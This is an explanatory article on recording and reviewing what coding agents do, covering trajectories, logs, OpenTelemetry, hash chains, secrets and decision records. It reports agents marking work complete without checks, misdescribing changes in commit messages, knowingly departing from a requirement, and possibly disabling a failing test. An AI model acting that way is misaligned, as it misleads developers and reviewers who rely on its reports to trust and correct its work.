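# Tracing what coding agents did and why: recording, checking and reviewing their decisions in software projects

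## What a coding agent does and what it leaves behind

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by repeatedly calling tools, such as file search, editing and test commands, until it reports a result. A developer might ask one to fix a bug and receive the changed files and a short message describing the fix. Before reporting back, the agent may have read dozens of files, dropped one design for another, and broken a test and repaired it. Traceability is the ability to find the run and decisions that produced a piece of code, and to find the code that a given run or decision produced.

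Tracing agents' decisions has become a practical concern because agents now write much of the code at some companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stated in the filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The figure is Anthropic's own and concerns a product it sells. According to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), Anthropic does not define a "contribution" in the filing, so it could be a single line or a whole set of changes, and the company warns that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics. Anthropic also describes engineers who spend more of their time directing and reviewing the model's work. Because reviewers did not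 write the code themselves, they need another way to find out how it came about.

### Repositories, diffs and review

A repository holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. Most projects keep that history with a program called Git. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. Developers save a finished change as a commit, which combines the diff with an author, a date and a short message. To add commits to the shared version of the project, they open a pull request, a proposal that others can comment on. In code review, a colleague reads the diff and either approves it or asks for corrections. Most repositories contain tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with the expected one.

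All of this predates coding agents. It assumes that a reviewer who is puzzled by a diff can ask the person who wrote it, which used to be a safe assumption.

### The agent's loop

The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file or run a command. The program around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs the model's tool calls and stores the log. In Anthropic's words, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A tool call is a structured request from the model to the harness, such as a test command with the name of the file to test.

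*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in Codex CLI, OpenAI's harness. The harness builds a prompt from the user's request and its own instructions and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call or a message for the user. If it returns a call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle stops when the model returns a message without a tool call. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

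The result a tool returns is called an observation. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a developer asking Claude Code to fix failing tests. The model might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again, with each result feeding into the next step. The model can therefore take into account only what the observations, the user and the harness have put into its prompt about the current state of the project. If no tool call opened a file and nobody supplied its contents, the agent did not read it, even if it later writes about the file confidently.

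### The trajectory

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, write the record of such a run as a sequence:

τ = (u₀, (m₁, c₁, o₁), …, (mₖ, cₖ, oₖ), m_final)

Here τ (tau) is the whole trajectory, and u₀ is the user's request with any constraints it sets. Each triple in brackets is one round of the loop, and there are k rounds. In round i, mᵢ is the text the agent wrote, such as a plan or an assumption; cᵢ is the tool call with its arguments; and oᵢ is the observation that came back. The closing message, m_final, contains the agent's summary of the change and of how it checked it. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure but calls the three parts of a round thought, action and observation.

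The order of the rounds and the pairing of calls with observations both carry information. A failed test, followed by an edit and a successful run of the same test, shows a repair that none of the three steps would show alone. Codex pairs each call with its output by giving both the same identifier.

Real logs are more complicated than the formula. Codex places several messages before the user's request, including a description of the working directory that it labels "user". The AutoCodeRover log reproduced in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) also uses the label "user" for both the bug report and a list of search functions that the agent may call. A "user" label therefore doesn't prove that a person typed the text. People can also send corrections in the middle of a run, which adds requests that the formula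 leaves out. The model may also produce reasoning text before it acts, but the log can hold very little of it. In Bolin's sample, the reasoning entry consists of a short readable summary and an encrypted block.

### An invented example: the duplicate charge

The following case is invented. A shop's app sends payment requests to a server, which passes them to an outside payment provider. When an answer takes too long, the app sends the request again, and some customers pay twice. A developer asks a coding agent to stop the duplicate charges when the app retries a payment (request u₀). The run takes six rounds.

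| Round | Agent message (m) | Tool call (c) | Observation (o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plans to find the payment code | Search the repository for "charge" | Matches in `payments/charge.py` and in several test files |
| 2 | Plans to read the charging function | Open `payments/charge.py` | Each request carries a unique key, which the app creates once per purchase and repeats on a retry; the function ignores it |
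| 3 | Considers a database lock, rejects it because it would hold a connection open while the provider answers, and chooses the request key | Edit the function to save every result under its key; add a test that sends one request twice in a row | The edits succeed |
| 4 | Plans to run the payment tests | Run `tests/test_charge.py` | Eight tests pass and one fails: a customer with a declined card tries again and gets the old refusal back |
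| 5 | Decides to save successful charges only | Edit the function | The edit succeeds |
| 6 | Plans to repeat the tests | Run `tests/test_charge.py` | All nine tests pass |

The closing message, m_final, reports that the bug is fixed and the tests pass. The agent's two designs work differently. A database lock on the order would make a second request for that order wait until the first had finished. With the request key, the server looks up whether it has already charged for that key and, if so, returns the earlier result. Apart from the new test, this is the whole diff:

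```diff
 def charge(request):
-    return provider.charge(request.customer, request.amount)
+    earlier = results.find(request.key)
+    if earlier:
+        return earlier
+    result = provider.charge(request.customer, request.amount)
+    if result.succeeded:
+        results.save(request.key, result)
+    return result
```

The code is short and looks sensible. It contains no sign of the lock, because the agent rejected that option before writing any code for it. The only trace of the failed test is the condition `if result.succeeded`. A developer who later tidies up the function can't tell from the diff that an earlier version lacked this condition and turned away customers whose card had been declined.

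The diff also doesn't show which checks the agent ran. A reader can't tell from it whether the new test passed, failed or never ran. Here the agent ran one test file and none of the others, including any that cover refunds or invoices. It also never ran the new test against the old code, so the run doesn't show that the test detects the original bug. Ceka and colleagues traced five repair agents across 500 real bug reports and found that the agents frequently failed to reproduce the reported bug with a test of their own and often picked the wrong tests for checking that existing behaviour still worked. Those agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, models from 2024, so the finding is better evidence that such gaps occur than of how common they are now.

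The most important missing check is whether the code handles two overlapping requests. The app retries because the provider is slow, so the retry may arrive while the original request is still waiting for an answer. Both requests would then look up the key and find nothing, and the customer would pay twice. The new test can't catch this because it sends its two requests one after the other. An experienced reviewer might spot the problem in the diff alone, but the trajectory gives a much clearer hint, because it shows that in round 3 the agent rejected the design that makes the second request wait.

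### Four questions about a piece of code

People who ask how some code came about may be asking any of four things, and different parts of the record bear on each.

The diff shows *what changed* better than the trajectory does. The calls cᵢ include every edit, even those later replaced or removed, such as the version in round 3 that saved refusals. Commands can also change files through calls that don't look like edits, as formatting tools routinely do.

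A reader can tell what the agent did from its calls and observations. A call's arguments show its scope. In this case the agent ran `tests/test_charge.py`, a narrower check than "the tests pass" might suggest. The observation shows the outcome. If the log is complete, a reader can also establish that no other test file ran, because the log has no call that ran one.

*What did it choose, and over what?* This is harder to answer, because an alternative leaves a trace only if the agent tried it or wrote about it. The agent tried saving every result, so that option shows up in an edit and a failed test. It never tried the lock. If its message in round 3 had said only "I'll use the request key", nothing in the trajectory would show that a lock had been an option. The model often makes choices of this size. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of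 about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and Claude makes most of those about how to do it. In the example, the developer decided that duplicate charges must stop but had no part in the choice between a key and a lock.

The request u₀ states the purpose of the agent's work, and the messages mᵢ state its reasons for what it did. The record supports some of these reasons better than others. The agent changed the code in round 5 because a test had failed, and o₄ records the failure. It rejected the lock because a lock would tie up database connections, but the only evidence for this is the agent's own statement, since no call measured how long the provider takes to answer or how many connections the server has to spare.

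Luo and colleagues describe a case in which an agent stated an assumption that turned out to be false. GPT-5.5, running in Codex CLI, had to extend cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into typed objects, so that it would keep a record's valid fields when others failed to convert. Developers can register their own conversion functions, known as hooks, with cattrs. At step 8 the agent wrote that it would build a separate path alongside the existing conversion code, and that this path would still call the registered hooks. A second agent, reviewing the result, registered a hook that always returned 999 and ran both paths. The existing path returned 999, but the new one bypassed the hook and returned 1. The message was useful for understanding the design and deciding what to check, but it was wrong about what the code did. A stated reason may also differ from what actually led the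 model to its choice.

To trace the condition `if result.succeeded` in the payment example, a developer would go from the line to the commit that introduced it, then to the session (one continuous run of the agent), and then to rounds 4 and 5. Someone who starts from the argument against the lock in round 3 may instead want to find the lines that now depend on it. Both routes need a stored trajectory and a link between it and the commit, such as a trailer (a structured line at the end of the commit message). A task can also stretch over several sessions. Each new session in Claude Code starts without the conversation history of the earlier ones, so if the developer returns the next day to have the function renamed, the lock may not appear in that day's log.

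By default, the code and the record also end up in different places. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a text file under the user's home directory on the machine where it runs. The commit goes to the shared repository, and a colleague who opens the pull request sees the diff, the commit message and any description that came with them. Unless somebody shares the file, the record of rounds 1 to 6 stays on the developer's laptop.

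## Recording the run and protecting the record

The transcript, a file on the developer's laptop, is readable but leaves some basic questions unanswered. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes an agent that sends the same payment instruction twice. The transcript may contain two requests and two responses, but it usually doesn't show whether the tool ran twice or one run left two entries, or whether the first request reached the payment service.

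One tool call involves several events. The harness sends the request, the outside service acts on it and returns an answer, and the harness saves the answer. In another of Jarmak's examples, an agent asks for a support ticket, the service creates ticket 8421, and the harness crashes before it saves the result. After a restart, the transcript may show only an unanswered request, and an agent that repeats it will create a second ticket. Jarmak recommends a separate, typed record for each event, so that a reader can at least see which event is uncertain. Jarmak supports this design argument with demonstrations but cites no controlled study that compares typed records with plain transcripts.

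### What to store for each step

A full record of a step covers who acted, on what inputs, with what intention, what the agent requested, what came back, what state the files were in afterwards, whether anything checked the result, and how the step ended. The record below covers round 5 of the payment example. The whole example is invented, including the session name.

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
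|---|---|---|
| Actor | Coding agent in session `pay-01`; model requested; model that answered | Harness and model provider |
| Inputs | Test output from round 4: one of nine tests fails, because a customer with a declined card gets the old refusal back | Test program |
| Intended action | "Save successful charges only" | Agent |
| Tool request | Call 5: edit `payments/charge.py`, adding `if result.succeeded` | Agent's call, logged by the harness |
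| Response | Call 5: edit succeeded | Editing tool |
| Resulting state | Hash of the file before and after the edit | Harness |
| Verification | Round 6: `tests/test_charge.py`, nine of nine pass, run on the file with the new hash | Test program |
| Final status | Edit applied; one test file passed afterwards | Derived from the rows above |

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Storing it with the test result records exactly which version of the file was tested. If someone edits the function again in round 7, the hash changes and the pass from round 6 no longer applies to the current code.

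The right-hand column is the reason for keeping the fields apart. If a log contains only "fixed the refusal bug, tests pass", a reader can't tell whether "tests pass" came from the test program or the agent. The cattrs agent's mistaken sentence about the registered hooks should be recorded in a field for statements of intent, so that nobody takes it for a fact about the code. Jarmak similarly argues that because an agent writes progress notes from a context that may already be wrong, proof of completion should come from a tool response, a commit identifier or an independent check of the files.

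In *Soei* (2026), Khan and K S of Intel describe a prototype program of the same name that reads coding-agent transcripts and builds structured records from them without interfering in the run. Under their rule for conflicting sources, the agent's own report of what it intended takes priority over anything an observer infers from its actions, but observations of what happened in the world take priority over the agent's report. Soei saves the evidence before interpreting it, so someone with better rules can interpret the same evidence again later.

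An edit also needs a status that can change. Soei first logs it as *proposed*, then changes the entry to *acknowledged* if the tool reports success, *rejected* if it reports failure, or *timed out* if no answer arrives. Suppose the edit in round 5 had failed because the text it was meant to replace had changed. A log that marked the edit as done when the agent requested it would show a condition that the file doesn't contain. In the sessions Khan and K S studied, 40 of 3,548 edit requests (1.1%) never succeeded. Errors this rare are easy to miss, and a reader of such a log can't tell which edits never succeeded. Pairing each request with its response takes almost no extra work, since harnesses such as Codex already give both the same identifier.

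### Transcripts, gateways and OpenTelemetry

No single source fills in all of these fields. Besides the transcript, many companies have a gateway, a program that forwards model calls from developers' tools to the model providers and logs them. The harness can also send monitoring data in a standard format, using naming conventions from OpenTelemetry, an open project. The first two columns below mainly follow *Tracing the Messy Middle* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026), and the third follows OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

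| Information | Transcript | Gateway log | OpenTelemetry data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | Yes | No | Yes, if available |
| Model requested | Yes | Yes | Yes, if available |
| Model that answered | No | Yes | Recommended |
| Text of prompts and messages | Yes | Depends on the gateway | Only if switched on |
| Commit that resulted | No | No | No standard field |

Hou and colleagues built a prototype, Agent Token Manager, that combines transcripts with the log of a local gateway. They ran it for 93 days with four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenClaw) across 23 projects. The transcripts contained 51 sessions with 6,775 model requests, which cost $552. The gateway recorded 91 of those requests, because it handled only requests made with an API key, a credential that a company issues for metered use. The other 6,684 (98.7%) came from agents logged in with a subscription and did not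 pass through the gateway.

The 98.7% figure reflects how this group logged in. A company that gives every developer an API key and routes all traffic through its gateway could see nearly everything. But Claude Code and Codex users commonly log in with a subscription, so anyone relying on a gateway log should first find out which traffic bypasses it.

In the second test, Hou and colleagues sent 60 requests from Claude Code through the gateway, whose routing rules passed them to MiniMax-M2.7. The gateway log recorded MiniMax-M2.7 for all 60, but Claude Code's transcript recorded the requested model, claude-sonnet-4-6. If one of those requests had led to a bad design, a developer with only the transcript would have blamed the wrong model. The gateway log alone would have shown the right model but not which session the request belonged to.

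The two records are hard to combine because they share no request identifier. Agent Token Manager pairs entries that have nearly the same time and matching model names and token counts. (Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text.) In the model-substitution test, comparing the requested name with the name of the model that answered would have failed for all 60 requests. The rule can work for substituted models only if it uses the requested name from both records. Hou and colleagues haven't measured their matching's error rate, and they say that nobody should trust results built on it until someone has. An unmatched transcript entry is also ambiguous, since the request may have bypassed the gateway or the matching may have failed.

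Both sources capture work that leaves nothing in the repository. Hou and colleagues describe a session in which the agent hits a usage limit, falls back to a cheaper model, receives an incorrect patch and stops after several failed repairs. It makes no commit, so the project's history contains no trace of the attempt. Sessions in their trial averaged 107 turns and ran to as many as 526, so an agent can do a lot of work before it stops.

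OpenTelemetry's conventions are meant to make records from different tools comparable. The basic unit is a span, a record of one operation with its start and end. The conventions define spans for running an agent, calling a model and executing a tool, and fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation and the number of tokens used. They also have separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, the distinction the 60-request test depended on. The recorded values can still be wrong. According to the conventions, even the provider's name is based on the recording program's best knowledge and may be incorrect. If a gateway swaps the model without notifying the harness, the harness can record only the model it requested.

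Message text is off by default because it may be sensitive, so a default export of the payment run would leave out the round 3 message in which the agent rejected the database lock. Spans like these are good for finding slow or expensive steps, but finding out why the agent chose the request key still requires the transcript or switching message text on.

The conventions are also unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider. In June 2026 the project moved the conventions to a separate repository, and Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they still had "Development" status there, with no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry also says that programs built on version 1.36 or earlier should not change what they send by default.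 Two tools can therefore follow the conventions and still use different names for the same thing, so it makes sense to store the conventions' version number with the data.

Claude Code can already send OpenTelemetry data and fills in many of the AI fields itself, according to documentation from Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software. Other frameworks need custom code, which takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry has been testing whether agents can write that code. A tool called Weaver checks the output against the conventions, and engineers review the result.

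Jarmak recommends starting from the shared names and adding fields as needed, such as the version of a file or the identifier of a payment. A record that uses the shared names can still be incomplete. If the code that produces the spans doesn't record whether the payment went through, the spans will have the same gap as the transcript. A program that collects spans in memory and sends them in batches will also lose the latest ones if it crashes, and those are the ones an investigator would most want to see.

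### What Soei found in 45 sessions

The most detailed measurements of real transcripts come from Soei. Khan and K S ran it on every transcript they found on Khan's workstation from GitHub Copilot's agent mode in the VS Code editor. The transcripts covered 45 sessions between 23 April and 5 October 2026, with 20,577 tool calls. The work included web portals, data pipelines, documentation and scripts for validating computer chips. Khan and K S divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next. The agent edited code in 893 of them.

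The study measured how often the agent handed work back without checking it after the last edit. It used a set of rules to identify any checks among the actions after that edit. Checks included running tests, compiling the code, running the changed script, sending a request to a local server and opening the page in a browser. To test the rules, Khan drew random samples of 30 episodes with a given label and read the tool names and commands to decide whether a check had taken place.

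The first version of the rules labelled 42.1% of the episodes unverified, but only 20 of the 30 in the sample deserved the label. It had missed build commands, for example, and short scripts that the agent had written to test its own work. After three revisions the share fell to 25.1%. In the final audit, 25 of 30 "unverified" labels were right (83.3%), as were 29 of 30 "verified" labels (96.7%). Khan and K S used these error rates to correct the result:

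0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

The first product is the share of episodes that the rules correctly labelled unverified, and the second is the share that they wrongly labelled verified. Their sum, 23.4% (95% interval 17.1% to 35.7%), estimates the share of episodes that were unverified.

This interval can be reproduced from the audit counts alone, so it covers only the uncertainty from checking 30 episodes per label. It doesn't cover differences between developers, agents or kinds of work. Its upper end is high because 30 episodes are too few to rule out that about one in six "verified" labels is wrong.

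The Soei prototype counts an episode as verified if a check ran, and doesn't detect whether the check passed. If the payment agent had stopped after round 4, with one test failing, Soei would still have counted the episode as verified. The share of episodes that ended without a *passing* check may therefore be higher than 23.4%. Soei also can't detect when developers try out a change by hand, so they may have checked some of the work it counted as unverified.

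Formal tests made up only 166 of the 3,697 checks (4.5%). Running the changed program accounted for 40.3%, browser checks for 20.5% and importing the changed code for 15.6%. An import shows that the code loads, which is a much weaker result than nine passing payment tests. A record used in review should therefore include the type and outcome of each check, because a single "verified" mark would hide both.

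Khan and K S also looked at the agent's to-do lists. Of 322 items that it marked completed after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no check between the edit and the mark. This figure isn't corrected for errors, because the audits covered episodes and not to-do items. It also includes items that were checked only after they were marked. If an agent ticks off five items and then runs the whole test suite, all five count as unchecked, even though it checked everything before handing the work back. The figure is good evidence that a completed item doesn't mean tested work, but it doesn't show that more than half of the items stayed untested.

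The sessions also built on each other. Khan and K S counted a hand-off when one session read a file that another session had been the last to change. They found 292 such links between 24 pairs of sessions, with a median gap of 8.8 days. A common shortcut treats two sessions as connected if the second starts within ten minutes of the first one ending. That rule flagged seven pairs, including six of the 24, and missed the other 18. The comparison is somewhat circular, because the file-based method produced the 24 pairs. The prototype also compares file paths and not contents, so it would report a link even if a person had rewritten the file in between. Still, a gap of days is plausible in ordinary software work, and a ten-minute window would miss a developer who comes back the next day to have the payment function renamed.

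A monitoring tool that limits how much of each transcript it reads loses the most data from long sessions, where a reader has the most to reconstruct. Nineteen of the 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours, and the longest lasted about 43 days. Only six transcripts exceeded 2 MiB (about two million characters), but a tool that stopped reading each transcript at that size would miss 48.1% of all the data, according to the paper's abstract. Elsewhere the paper gives 48.1% as those six files' total share of the data, which would make the loss somewhat smaller.

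Soei's results come from one developer and one product, and Agent Token Manager's come from one small group. The people who built each tool also ran its study, chose the definitions and reported the results, and both papers argue that tools like theirs are necessary. Khan also judged the audit samples for rules he had made himself. Khan and K S call their work a pilot, and Hou and colleagues say that theirs shows only that the problems exist.

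That is roughly the right way to use them. One careful case is enough to show that subscription traffic can bypass a gateway, that a transcript can name the wrong model, or that an agent can tick off an item before checking it. The rates are less certain. Soei's main figure fell from 42.1% to 25.1% when the definition of a check changed, a drop about as large as the full width of its interval, and a different developer could change it again. Khan and K S point to AgentLens, a study that found faults in 10.7% of successful benchmark runs. But that figure also includes repeated retries and changes that broke working code, so it doesn't confirm the 23.4%. A team that wants a rate for its own work would do better to measure it. Khan and K S say their scripts run on any folder of Copilot agent transcripts, though they can't release their own data because it contains passwords and other secrets.

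### Detecting later changes with a hash chain

A transcript is an ordinary file, so anyone with write access can alter it, and an agent that runs commands under the developer's account may have that access. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It uses the SHA-256 function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code.

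Each new event gets a hash computed from the previous hash and the event itself:

hash = SHA-256(previous hash, event)

Here are the last three rounds of the payment example as a chain. The first event has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting word, as in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026). The hashes here are invented and shorter than real ones, which have 64 characters.

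| Event | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test run: one of nine tests fails | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| 2. Edit to `payments/charge.py` succeeds | 7c1e | b940 |
| 3. Test run: nine of nine tests pass | b940 | 2fd6 |

Suppose someone later rewrites event 1 as "nine of nine tests pass" to hide that an earlier version turned customers away. A checking program recomputes the first hash, finds that it is no longer 7c1e and reports a mismatch. If the person replaces 7c1e with the new value, the program finds the mismatch at event 2 instead, because event 2 still refers to 7c1e. Removing event 2 also breaks the link between its neighbours.

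The hash chain takes little storage and is quick to check. Soei's chain for all 45 sessions held 42,398 events in 15.2 MB, a fifth the size of the transcripts, and checking it took 0.34 seconds on a laptop. Khan and K S changed one entry in the middle, and the check detected it. This change was easy to detect because they left the later hashes unchanged.

Someone who controls the whole file can recompute every hash after the change, and the forged chain will then pass the check. They can also cut events off the end, because the first two events still form a valid chain without event 3. The remedy is to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't alter it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, suggests storage that blocks overwriting or a public log that only accepts additions. The copy protects only the events recorded before it was made,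 so a team that stores a hash once a day leaves the current day's events exposed.

A hash chain cannot show whether an event was true when the harness wrote it. In the 60-request test, the transcript named claude-sonnet-4-6 for answers that came from MiniMax-M2.7, and a hash chain would have preserved that error. It would also preserve a log entry that marked an edit as done before the edit failed, or an agent's false report about its work. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), which proposes storing such hashes on a blockchain, claims only that the hash can show that a record existed and that nobody has changed it since. It lists forged tool records and messages that never entered the log among the remaining threats. An unrecorded event leaves no gap in the chain, because the chain links only recorded events.

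### Secrets and deletion

Protecting a record from changes makes it more important to control what goes into it. Khan and K S searched the 45 sessions for text that looked like a password, access token or private key, and found it in 1,326 records from 16 sessions. Some patterns were loose, such as anything that resembled a password assignment, so the total may include false alarms. A stricter count of known token formats gave 208 matches, from five distinct tokens.

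The five tokens became 208 matches because the agent kept repeating them. Of the 1,326 records, only 44 were human prompts, while 654 were the agent's messages and 628 were the arguments of its tool calls. A developer who pastes a token into one prompt may therefore find it in dozens of later entries, and anyone who receives the transcript also receives the token. Deleting the original prompt doesn't remove the later copies, so the safe response is to replace the token.

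Soei avoids the problem by filtering before it saves anything. For each type of event, it keeps only fields on an approved list, which by default leaves out messages, commands and tool output. It then scans what remains for secrets and replaces file paths with hashes. Its own record of the 45 sessions contained no matches. But a reviewer couldn't answer most questions about the payment fix from such a record. It would show an edit to some code file, followed by a check, without the failing test's message or the argument against the lock.

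A team that needs those details has to keep some text and accept some risk. It can scan the text for known secret patterns before storing it, though this will miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. It can also store the text apart from the chain and delete it earlier, as *aiAuthZ* does. Its chain covers a hash of each text and the decision taken, while the text is stored in encrypted fields. After a set period, the system clears those fields, marks the entries as redacted and adds the deletion to the chain as a new event. The chain still passes the check because its hashes never depended on the encrypted text. Even after the deletion, someone could guess a short text, hash the guess and compare it with the stored hash, so the team needs to remove secrets before hashing the text.

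How long to keep the text depends on its use. Jarmak warns that storing everything indefinitely creates uncontrolled costs and a growing amount of sensitive material, but that deleting records too early can also do damage. If a team deletes the record that a payment went through, a restarted agent may send the payment again. Records for tracing code stay useful for a long time, since a developer may ask about `if result.succeeded` years after a 30-day limit on transcripts has removed the only account of the failed test. A short note of the decision, stored separately from the transcript, would survive that limit.

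### Using the record to monitor developers

A log of what an agent did also shows how someone worked with it, including when they were active, how often they had to correct the agent, how many attempts they abandoned and what the work cost. Jarmak notes that the fixed identifiers that make a record easy to search can also reveal relationships between people, agents and actions, and that a central store gives its operator considerable power to observe.

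Hou and colleagues suggest that a team could use such comparisons for coaching. In one of their scenarios, a senior engineer gets an accepted fix in two or three requests, while a junior engineer averages nine on the same kind of bug. They recognise that a manager could use the same numbers to rank people, and they propose safeguards as defaults. Developers would have to opt in and could withdraw. Individual feedback would stay separate from reports to management, which would cover only groups above a minimum size. Raw transcripts would be kept for a limited time, and the rules would forbid ranking individuals by these metrics.

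The trial didn't test these safeguards, and some are easier to enforce than others. Software can block reports on a group of three, but it can't stop a manager with access to the raw files from reading them, so enforcing the ban on ranking depends on who has that access. Replacing names with codes doesn't help much in a small team, where the project and the time of day are often enough to identify the person.

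The numbers are also poor measures of skill. A developer who takes on the hardest bugs will have more failed attempts, and so will one who tells the agent to run the tests after every edit. Developers who expect a manager to count their failed runs have a reason to do difficult work outside the recorded sessions, and the record will then lack the runs that a later reader would most need to see.

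## Recording decisions and the alternatives rejected

The transcript of the payment run mentions the database lock only because the agent happened to write about it in round 3. To keep such choices reliably, a team needs decision records, which are stored statements of what somebody chose, which alternatives they rejected, and why.

### Why a log of commands misses the choice

A request leaves many questions open, and the code has to settle all of them. For example, "Stop the duplicate charges when the app retries a payment" doesn't specify what should happen when a retry overlaps with the first request. The agent's code charges twice in that case, and nothing in the code shows that the request left the question open.

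Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, calls such a choice an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the program behaves as if it held, and at least one other choice would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently. One of Wu's examples is a request for a login system that checks a user's credentials and returns a session token. A typical model-written answer stores passwords with MD5, a hash function too weak for the purpose, but tests of the login pass because the login works. Wu found at least two implicit assumptions in each of 180 generated programs, and 3.8 on average. All the prompts were ambiguous, so the average is weak evidence about more detailed requests.

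Agents also depart from requirements they have understood. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, that was extending cattrs to keep valid fields when others fail to convert. The task asked for a method that repairs the failed fields with new data and preserves the valid ones. The agent first considered applying the new data only to the failed fields, which would have met the requirement. It then chose to merge everything, although this could overwrite valid fields, and wrote in its reasoning text that the result was "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". The code failed two of 69 tests. A reader of the diff would not learn of the agent's doubt, and many logs contain no readable reasoning text.

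The commands an agent runs don't show why it ran them. *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that comments out line 22 of a test file, followed by a test run. The command would be the same whether the agent was briefly disabling a check to see what else would fail or switching it off because it couldn't satisfy it.

### What a decision record contains

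Software teams recorded decisions long before coding agents existed. The most common format is the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard popularised in 2011. Each record is a short document that describes one significant decision, its context, its consequences and its status (proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded). Teams keep superseded records so that readers can follow how a design changed. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), neither this format nor the older ones that list questions, options and arguments have a field for the authority that settled the matter. This omission is serious when agents make decisions. In the payment example, the agent chose the request key without the developer, so a record that reads "we chose the request key" would mislead readers about who decided.

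Jarmak adds that a record should let someone reassess the choice later. It should therefore include the evidence available at the time, the rejected alternatives and the version of the model that made the choice.

Architecture decision records suit large, infrequent decisions, such as which database to use. Few teams would write one for the payment fix, and an agent makes choices of that size constantly. The four methods below are meant for these smaller decisions.

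| Method | Who writes the record, and when | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Structured commit message (Lore) | The agent, when it commits | None; only a description |
| Required type and reason (epistemic agent) | The agent, before each command | 400 runs with two models |
| List of answered design questions (Aporia) | The developer, before the agent writes code | Study with 14 programmers |
| Distinguishing test (decision pin) | A model and the developer, before the agent writes code | 40 small programming tasks |

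### A structured commit message

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes putting the decision into the commit message. The first line gives the purpose of the change, a short paragraph explains the background, and a block of trailers follows. Lore defines nine trailers, all optional. Here is the payment fix in this format:

```text
Stop a retried payment from charging the customer twice

The app retries a request when the response is slow. The retry uses the same key, so charge() returns the earlier result for that key.

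Constraint: The app must reuse the key when it retries a purchase
Rejected: Database lock | holds a connection while the provider answers
Rejected: Save every result | declined customers get the old refusal
Confidence: medium
Scope-risk: narrow
Reversibility: clean
Directive: Keep the check on result.succeeded
Tested: tests/test_charge.py, nine of nine pass
Not-tested: All other test files, including refunds and invoices
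```

The ninth trailer, `Related`, would point to another commit. Before changing a file, an agent or developer can run `lore context` with the file's path to list the decisions that affected it. A developer who wants to tidy up `if result.succeeded` would then find the instruction to keep it and the reason.

The format needs nothing beyond Git. Stetsenko argues that it also takes little effort, since the agent already has the information and a person only has to review the text. But that review can easily fail, because a hurried developer may approve whatever the agent wrote, and software can detect a missing field but not an invented reason. The `Not-tested` line covers only the gaps its author knows about. Nothing in the payment run suggests that the agent thought of overlapping requests, so its commit message wouldn't list them as untested.

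Git stores the message and the diff together, so a Lore record always matches its change, while a separate document can go stale. But nobody can correct the record without rewriting the project's history. If the team adds a lock next year, the old commit will still list the lock as rejected, and readers will have to find the newer commit too.

Stetsenko has not tested Lore. The proposed trial would have two teams work on the same project for six months, one with Lore and one with conventional commit messages. It would measure, among other things, how often agents suggest approaches the team has already rejected.

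*Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts* (Sun, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studied 63 commits from five Java projects, made in or before 2021. The commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. Rejected alternatives, where anyone had recorded them, were more often in bug reports and pull requests. Agents can write explanations. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) classifies 70.4% of 2,823 commit messages as high quality, but only 31.3% of those from OpenAI Codex. Messages can also misdescribe the change. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), which covers 277 changes to instruction files for agents, 59.8% of the kinds of change claimed in the messages had no match in the actual change. A `Rejected` trailer would at least prompt the agent for information that commit messages usually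 lack, but it wouldn't ensure that the answer was accurate.

### A type and a reason for every command

The epistemic agent, a design from Martin Monperrus's group at KTH in Stockholm, makes the explanation a condition of acting. The harness won't run a shell command unless the agent also supplies a reason of at least 20 characters and one of seven types:

| Type | What the agent declares |
|---|---|
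| `collect-info` | It is looking at something to understand it |
| `test-hypothesis` | It is running an experiment to confirm or refute a belief |
| `verify` | It is repeating a known check on finished work |
| `setup` | It is preparing the environment |
| `change-state` | It is making a lasting change that belongs to the result |
| `revert` | It is undoing an earlier change that proved wrong |
| `cleanup` | It is removing its own temporary files |

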